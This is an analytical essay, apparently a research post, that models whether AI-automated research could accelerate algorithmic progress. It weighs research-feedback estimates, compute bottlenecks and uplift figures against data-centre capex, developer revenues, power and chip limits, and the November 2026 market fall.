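A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is research effort, which combines the work of people and AI agents with the chips they use for experiments. The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, but λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

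Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k·R^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. AI companies have so far avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ/β is above 1, stays constant if the ratio is 1, and falls if the ratio is below 1. The table below sets β at 1 and assumes the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

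| λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years |

At a ratio of 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, because 2^(−0.2) is 0.87. At 0.7, each takes about 1.23 times as long. The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, and the size of β affects how sharply. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, the ratio would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the one before.

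The accelerating case can't continue forever, because its doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would take less than four years. By the fourteenth doubling, researchers would have to double efficiency in under a month, which could be less time than it takes to train and test one new model. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, falls rapidly towards zero. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can make it at most twice as fast.

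If λ/β is below 1, efficiency keeps rising at a falling rate rather than reaching a plateau. In a model published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that fully automating AI research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. If the pace jumped eightfold and λ/β were 0.7, with β still at 1, progress would slow from then on, but it would return to the old pace only after efficiency had risen about a thousandfold. That rise would take about two years, compared with five at the old pace. AI could therefore advance well past an intermediate stage even if the feedback loop weakened.

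### How quickly ideas become harder to find

For most technologies, ideas clearly get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. They also cite estimates, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, that progress in software and AI algorithms would not accelerate if the number of researchers stayed constant.

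This evidence shows that β is above zero, but not whether λ/β is above 1. Researchers can estimate that ratio from past growth. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, both measured in logarithms.

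Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at the leading companies triples every year. They base this on staff numbers, which have grown two to three times a year, and on the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3 times a year. They also assume that efficiency triples every year, so their estimate of λ/β is exactly 1. Other efficiency estimates they list would give very different results.

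| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 |

The growth rate of effort is also uncertain. If effort had grown fivefold a year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply a ratio of about 0.7. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Effort may therefore now be growing faster than staff numbers and chip purchases suggest, though nobody outside the company knows how large that share has become.

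The estimates are consistent with progress either accelerating or fading. They also treat effort as one quantity, as if more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

### When researchers have to wait for chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing time. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the researchers said the time experiments take to run was the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

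Suppose a laboratory's researchers design ten experiments a week and its chips can run ten. If AI makes the researchers ten times as fast, they design 100 a week, but the chips still run only ten. Labour and compute are then complements, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. But if the faster researchers can predict which experiments will fail, or learn the same thing from much smaller ones, labour and compute are substitutes, because the extra labour replaces compute.

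The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. It is zero if they are useful only in fixed proportions. The next table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if both inputs start out equally important.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
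| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress can then accelerate on fixed hardware only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling and the λ/β test applies in full. If σ is exactly 1, λ/β must be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. If labour and compute were equally important, a λ/β of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and progress would fade instead of accelerating.

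Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending. They used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages and chip prices from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 2 and researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher. The companies shifted towards compute even more strongly than this. The estimate was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

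An experiment may have to be nearly as large as a frontier model to be informative, so Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Each such experiment became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper. The companies kept running them anyway, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. The new estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

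The conflict persisted in nearly all of their checks. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimates were 1.49 and −0.77. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just inside the range where a ceiling exists.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this assumption means that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be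 based on different classifications of the same work, but they differ far too much to justify relying on a constant ratio of one third.

Another reply to the bottleneck argument does not depend on σ. A new method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also halves the compute needed for many experiments, so the same chips can run twice as many. Both labour and experiments then grow with algorithmic efficiency, and the loop can speed up even if the two are complements. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability. If they have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, the saved compute goes into more capable models and the number of experiments stays the same.

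Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers could extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, they could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer saved little compute in small models and far more in large ones, so researchers who had tested it only at small scale would have underestimated its value.

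### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Researchers can also use the same kind of model to work backwards from an observed speedup to the amount of AI help needed to produce it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does this with METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before. She did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

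Cotra attributes the doubled pace of progress to AI, although METR concluded only that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. She treats capability as effective compute, and since growth in training compute did not speed up, algorithms must account for the whole change. If compute and algorithms had each supplied half of the earlier progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

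She next assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that σ is 1. Multiplying labour by ten then multiplies progress by the square root of ten, as in the table above. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra compute, AI must therefore multiply labour by four to nine, the square of that speedup.

Finally, she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, the uplift is now about tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

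Small changes to these assumptions have large effects. The table below shows how the results change with the importance of labour relative to experimental compute. It is based on METR's range for the overall pace and the assumption that algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, and it leaves out the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Uplift if labour's share is 0.7 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.3 |
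|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 10 | 25 | about 210 |

The final adjustment is just as sensitive. If λ/β is 1, tripling the pace of algorithms requires research effort to grow 27-fold a year instead of threefold. Hiring and chip purchases would still supply threefold growth, so AI would have to supply a further ninefold. With labour making up half of research effort, the labour uplift would have to grow 81-fold a year, or triple every three months. An uplift of nine at the start would reach 27 by the end of the first quarter. If the true uplift is only about ten after several months, then either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than a λ/β of 1 implies, or something other than AI labour is contributing more than Cotra assumes.

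Cotra notes that her result is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but this is weak support because METR gives those polls very little weight. The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic implies a lower number. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI does not speed up the rest, the same square-root formula gives an uplift of about 2.8. Some of the extra code is needlessly long or barely useful, which would lower the figure, while AI help with other tasks would raise it. The figure also predates Anthropic's newest internal models.

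The calculation shows that if AI has doubled a company's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers' work by considerably more than a factor of two, since researchers are only one of the inputs. It does not show that the speedup will compound. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The speedup will compound only if gains in capability produce enough additional research to more than offset the growing difficulty of making progress.

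### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether they do. Real AI systems do not yet replace researchers one for one, so the simple λ/β test is not enough. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

(λ/β) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency)

They estimate the first quantity at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate the last quantity at 6.5, so ten times the effective compute raises the score by about 15 points. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

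The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, staff surveyed for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated a roughly fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that rise is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because staff probably overestimated their uplift and labour is only part of research effort.

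They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback loop appears to be getting stronger. In a METR note (2026), team members Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the numbers a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The result depends on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would exceed it. But a tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with the ECI. Combined with fourfold yearly growth in training compute, it would raise the index by about 24 points a year at the slope Cunningham and colleagues use, whereas the public index has risen by only about 15 a year. A yearly gain of 2.5 to 3 times fits much better.

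The calculation also predates METR's November findings, but adding them doesn't clearly change the answer. Anthropic's own index rose by roughly 30 points in the year to October 2026. If AI multiplied labour by ten during that year and labour makes up half of research effort, effort rose by a factor of about 3.2, or about 4% for each index point, compounded. Even if labour were the only input, effort would have risen by only about 8% per point. Cotra could be right about the size of the uplift and Cunningham and colleagues about the loop, because AI can double the pace of research while further acceleration still depends on companies adding staff and chips.

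Averages over a year could hide a recent change. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased AI's usefulness to researchers much more than the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so the effect of each additional point has probably been rising. Staff-reported uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model in October. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold only if the newer model scored at most about five points higher, or about two if labour is half of research effort. Anthropic currently gains five points in about two months. The threshold may therefore be close, but self-reported uplift is too unreliable to show that anyone has crossed it.

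Judgement about research may matter more than speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time. If AI starts choosing experiments better than people do, each experiment will yield more, and a shortage of chips will hold research back less.

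### Why an acceleration might stop early

The loop could also weaken after a fast start. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows to the pace of the people with ladders. Similarly, if an AI agent can find only the easier improvements, progress would speed up and then slow to the pace of human researchers. A company that extrapolated from the agent's early contribution would greatly overestimate its later one.

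AI may likewise be good at improving only some parts of model training. Suppose training has two stages that each cost 50, and AI makes one ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 100 to 55. Further improvements to that stage can never bring the total below 50, so a gain that looked like the start of an acceleration can at most halve the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to verify, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a test may require a large training run.

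The best new algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. AI could then invent them quickly, but companies would still have to wait for the chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that past evidence may overstate this bottleneck, because researchers may have developed methods that suit large models in the expectation that compute would keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed size.

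An acceleration could also remain narrow. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI stayed at an intermediate stage in much of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also describe how it might spread, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn new tasks from very few examples.

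All these calculations hold the supply of chips and data fixed, but better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop, so the two together can pass the threshold even if neither would alone. At 9% a point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. They would work more slowly than the research loop, because companies have to win customers, raise money and build data centres before the new chips can contribute to research.

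## What company accounts and infrastructure show about investment

Revenue from better models helps fund more chips, and this funding passes through several companies. Customers pay developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend much of the money on computing capacity. Cloud companies build the data centres that supply it, and investors and lenders cover the costs that customer revenue doesn't yet meet. Developers use the chips to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. If money runs short at any stage, compute grows more slowly.

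### What the builders are spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The last column of the table shows free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capex. The free cash flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

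| Company | Capex, third quarter | Expected capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over. They now spend more than their operations bring in, yet the largest technology companies still report record profits. They can do so because a company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use it. Alphabet puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into buildings, which last much longer. If the buildings last 20 years on average,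 only about an eighth of a year's spending counts against profit in the first full year of use. The rest reduces profits in later years, even if the chips earn nothing.

Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect a large increase in spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion that year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion, which would exceed the companies' own cash by about $163 billion. They have already begun to raise the difference by selling bonds, $218 billion of them in the first nine months of 2026 when Oracle is included. Meta also plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

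Bank of America's figures imply that the companies' operations will generate about $1 trillion in cash in 2027. If capex grew by 77% in 2028, roughly its 2026 rate, it would reach $2.1 trillion. The companies would have to raise more than $1 trillion from outside that year unless their cash flow also grew.

### What the developers earn

Anthropic filed a share prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so outsiders can't check its revenue in the same way. US rules require an auditor to approve the annual accounts in a prospectus, but half-year figures don't need a full audit.

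| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | Annual accounts, which require an audit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which require an audit |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company-stated, in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion (run rate) | Company-stated |
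| OpenAI, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion (run rate) | Unnamed sources |

The first three figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the fourth comes from Bloomberg, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief gave the 2025 figure, according to Sherwood News. The latest OpenAI figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and warrants caution, because reports in August put the run rate at just over $40 billion. Anthropic would take in $67 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so the two companies' combined run rate may now be about $137 billion.

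Todd wrote in the spring that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and asked whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it had caught up or slow to OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 2.5 from the first quarter to the second, but by only 1.45 from the second to the third. The later figure is equivalent to 4.4-fold growth a year, so Anthropic looks like it is slowing toward OpenAI's rate, though one quarter is too little to settle the question. Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, and he expects growth to pick up again.

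Anthropic's costs are growing more slowly than its revenue. The company spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of that was an accounting charge. Investors hold notes that they can exchange for Anthropic shares, and the company must record a loss when a rise in its valuation makes those notes worth more.

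The larger risk lies in contracts for future capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of these agreements, of which Anthropic must pay $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The New York Times' tally, which includes conditional deals, comes to as much as $807 billion over the coming decade.

Anthropic's $807 billion of compute contracts comes to $81 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, the company would need about $147 billion of revenue a year, a little over twice its present pace. It would reach that level in about six months at the third-quarter growth rate. Anthropic can therefore afford slower growth, but not a long period with no growth. At the present level of revenue, the full set of contracts would cost more than the company takes in, and the part it can't cancel would take about two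 thirds of revenue.

### Why compute growth has to slow

The total compute available for AI is growing about threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of this growth comes from increased spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as it did the year before. If capex also grows by a factor of 1.77 a year, the amount of compute companies buy grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

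Capex can't keep growing at that rate for long. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2026 plans at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The October guidance is close to this. The table extends the growth and compares it with the revenue of frontier AI developers, which starts from 80,000 Hours' estimate of about $100 billion a year.

| Year | Capex, growing 77% a year | Revenue, tripling each year | Revenue, doubling each year |
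|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $8.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The US economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year and the world economy about $120 trillion. Capex of $4 trillion would equal an eighth of current US output and more than 3% of the world's. If it kept growing at the same rate, capex would exceed current US output by 2033.

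If revenue triples every year, it overtakes capex in 2030. Frontier AI revenue has grown at least that fast since 2022, and 80,000 Hours puts the rate for 2026 so far at 5.5 times. But $8 trillion is a quarter of current US output, and 80,000 Hours thinks systems that earned $10 trillion would probably be close to AGI. If revenue only doubles each year, capex stays far ahead of it, and lenders would have to believe in a much larger payoff later. Anyone who expects compute to keep growing at its present rate until 2030 is therefore close to assuming that AI will do a large share of paid work by then.

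Even if capex stopped growing, cheaper chips would let companies buy 1.5 times as much new compute each year as the year before. But Todd found that the cost of renting an AI chip had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% a year.

Capex growth may be about to slow. If capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, it will have risen about 37%, and compute purchases would grow by a factor of about 2.1 instead of 2.7. Bank of America's estimate implies that capex would grow at most 59% and compute purchases by a factor of about 2.4. In either case, capex would set a dollar record but grow by a smaller percentage than before. Percentage growth matters more for capability because each further gain requires multiplying the previous compute.

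80,000 Hours expects compute to keep growing at its recent pace until at least 2028 and to reach limits around 2030. Toby Ord, in a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute, expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Epoch AI has estimated that the physical supplies for compute growth could last until 2030, but that estimate doesn't cover whether anyone will pay for them.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

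Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay AI capabilities. They use the same research formula as the growth models, with one simplification: better algorithms come only from compute spent on experiments, and extra researchers, human or artificial, don't help. If experiments and training runs keep their shares of total compute, then after a short adjustment

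growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents the better algorithms that more experiments produce. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

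Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little or too much text for their size. The lines flattened a little at the top, which would make returns to compute lower at the frontier. The researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

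The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. An AI system that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The second delay is longer because the tasks AI systems can complete 80% of the time are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth needed to reach one month falls in the slow period.

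These dates are already too late, because they assume a seven-month doubling time and horizons have since grown much faster. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about 40 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

Slower growth would still delay harder milestones. The best 80% horizon was about three hours in September 2026. At the same pace of growth, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2029. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, it would get there in early 2031.

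The faster growth also counts against the model itself. Horizons began doubling almost twice as quickly in 2024, without a matching increase in the growth rate of training compute. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased the gains from each unit of compute, and another new method could do so again. The model assumes that AI researchers can't improve algorithms without more chips. If they can, it is too pessimistic. METR took a milder view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced its measure. It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons "somewhat", with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

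### Power, chips and permission to build

Companies with enough money may still be unable to build fast enough. Goldman Sachs expects US data centres to need 66 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. But the bank expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, and about 50% of that planned for 2028, to open on schedule.

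A late grid connection can idle equipment that costs far more than the connection. A forum discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that a five-gigawatt campus would cost $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing equipment. Without power, the chips earn nothing and become outdated as newer ones are released. Such delays have begun to appear in company forecasts. Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

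Chip production is a separate limit. For years the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could quickly increase its output of AI chips by switching factory space from mobile phone chips. AI chips now take up about half of its most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so their share can double only once more. After that, the supply of new computing power can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories and designers make each chip more powerful.

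An AI chip also needs fast memory and a manufacturing stage, called advanced packaging, that joins the memory to the processor. A shortage of either delays chips even when the processors are finished. Memory is already scarce enough to affect sales. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) reports that Intel issued a weak forecast linked to a memory shortage, although its data-centre revenue had risen 78%.

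Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large training runs could become given limits on power, chip production, training data and communication delays inside data centres. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and about what fourfold annual growth would produce. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chip production. The study estimated what companies could build if they chose to spend the money, and did not predict that they would.

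Local opposition tightens the power limit. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and opposed the centres in all but one, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or rein in construction. A pause on approvals in Texas would mainly affect projects that don't yet have permits, so much of its effect on compute would come a year or more later.

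UBS analysts estimate that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If capacity would otherwise double that year, losing 30% of the additions would still leave 70% growth. Companies could also build some of the lost capacity in other states or countries.

Developers were already abandoning some projects. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter. A trend is hard to calculate because earlier counts include projects that opponents only delayed. The $64 billion is also not directly comparable with quarterly capex, since a project's announced value covers several years of building.

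### Is the boom a bubble?

AI investment is a bubble if investors are paying for capacity that will never earn back its cost. Jeff Bezos called the boom "kind of an industrial bubble" in October 2025, and Sam Altman said that many parts of AI were "kind of bubbly", according to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*.

Some of the concern is about companies paying one another. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends the money on that company's cloud, the cloud company reports $10 billion of new revenue even though no outside customer has bought anything.

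Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers, rather than investors, have paid for most of the compute it has used so far. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. The same can't be assumed of OpenAI, which hasn't published accounts, or of Anthropic's future contracts, which are much larger than its past spending.

Another concern is that customers aren't getting their money's worth. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Yet Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much with it, even though most pay by use and could easily cut back.

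Both findings can be true if a minority of companies benefit a lot. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and much of its growth comes from software development and office work. The demand looks real, but it depends on fewer customers and kinds of work than the totals suggest. If AI remained at an intermediate stage, revenue could therefore stop growing well before it reached the trillions.

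An overbuilt industry would also have idle capacity and falling prices. An analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) says the boom differs from the dot-com era because customers are using what companies build. The rise in chip rental prices in the spring also suggests strong demand. This is good evidence that the spending of 2024 and 2025 was not wasted, but it doesn't show that customers will buy another trillion dollars of capacity.

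Debt is the strongest part of the bubble argument, especially for the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. By late November investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A company that borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it over six years needs about $197 million a year at 5% interest and $286 million at 18%. At the higher rate, it would have to earn 45% more from the same chips to cover its payments, while competing with cloud companies that borrow at far lower rates.

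If the neoclouds failed, their chips would still work, and new owners could probably buy them at a discount. Total compute would not fall, but it would grow more slowly because fewer companies would be ordering chips. A bursting bubble would therefore look more like the slower path than a sudden stop in AI progress, unless the largest companies also cut their spending.

### The market fall of November 2026

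Share prices began to fall in late October, when third-quarter results showed how much cash companies were spending on data centres. The four largest builders together lost almost $900 billion in market value. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it published its results.

The sharpest fall came on 5 November, two days after the elections. The Nasdaq lost 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, lost almost $450 billion of market value, and a fund that tracks chip companies had its worst day since March 2020. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall to the votes against data centres. Investors also had financial reasons to sell, because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates for the first time since 2023 and long-term government borrowing costs were at levels last seen in 2002.

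Some AI companies still attracted investors. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion through its public offering and a private share sale, and its shares rose 17% on their first day, 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*. Less than a week later, they were trading well below the offer price. Dell, which makes AI servers, fell 7% on 25 November even though it had raised its sales forecast for the third time that year.

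Some smaller companies did delay or abandon plans to sell shares. The data-centre operator DayOne put off a share sale of up to $5 billion. AirTrunk delayed a listing in Singapore until 2027, and Firmus Grid had already abandoned one in Australia in October. These decisions leave less money for future building, though they don't necessarily cancel projects already under way.

Orders from the largest companies held up. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of quarterly data-centre revenue in mid-November, of which about $60 billion came from the large cloud companies, according to the German market report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. It forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter. But customers order chips months ahead, so these figures mostly reflect decisions from before the fall. The big companies' promises to spend more in 2027 also date from October. Neither Nvidia's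 figures nor these promises yet reflect the higher borrowing costs and the new governors, which would mainly affect capacity due in 2028.

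## What export controls and rivalry have done to the pace

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. The restrictions are the closest thing to a natural experiment on compute, because another country's decision suddenly cut China's supply. If compute matters as much as scaling experiments suggest, Chinese models should have fallen behind American ones.

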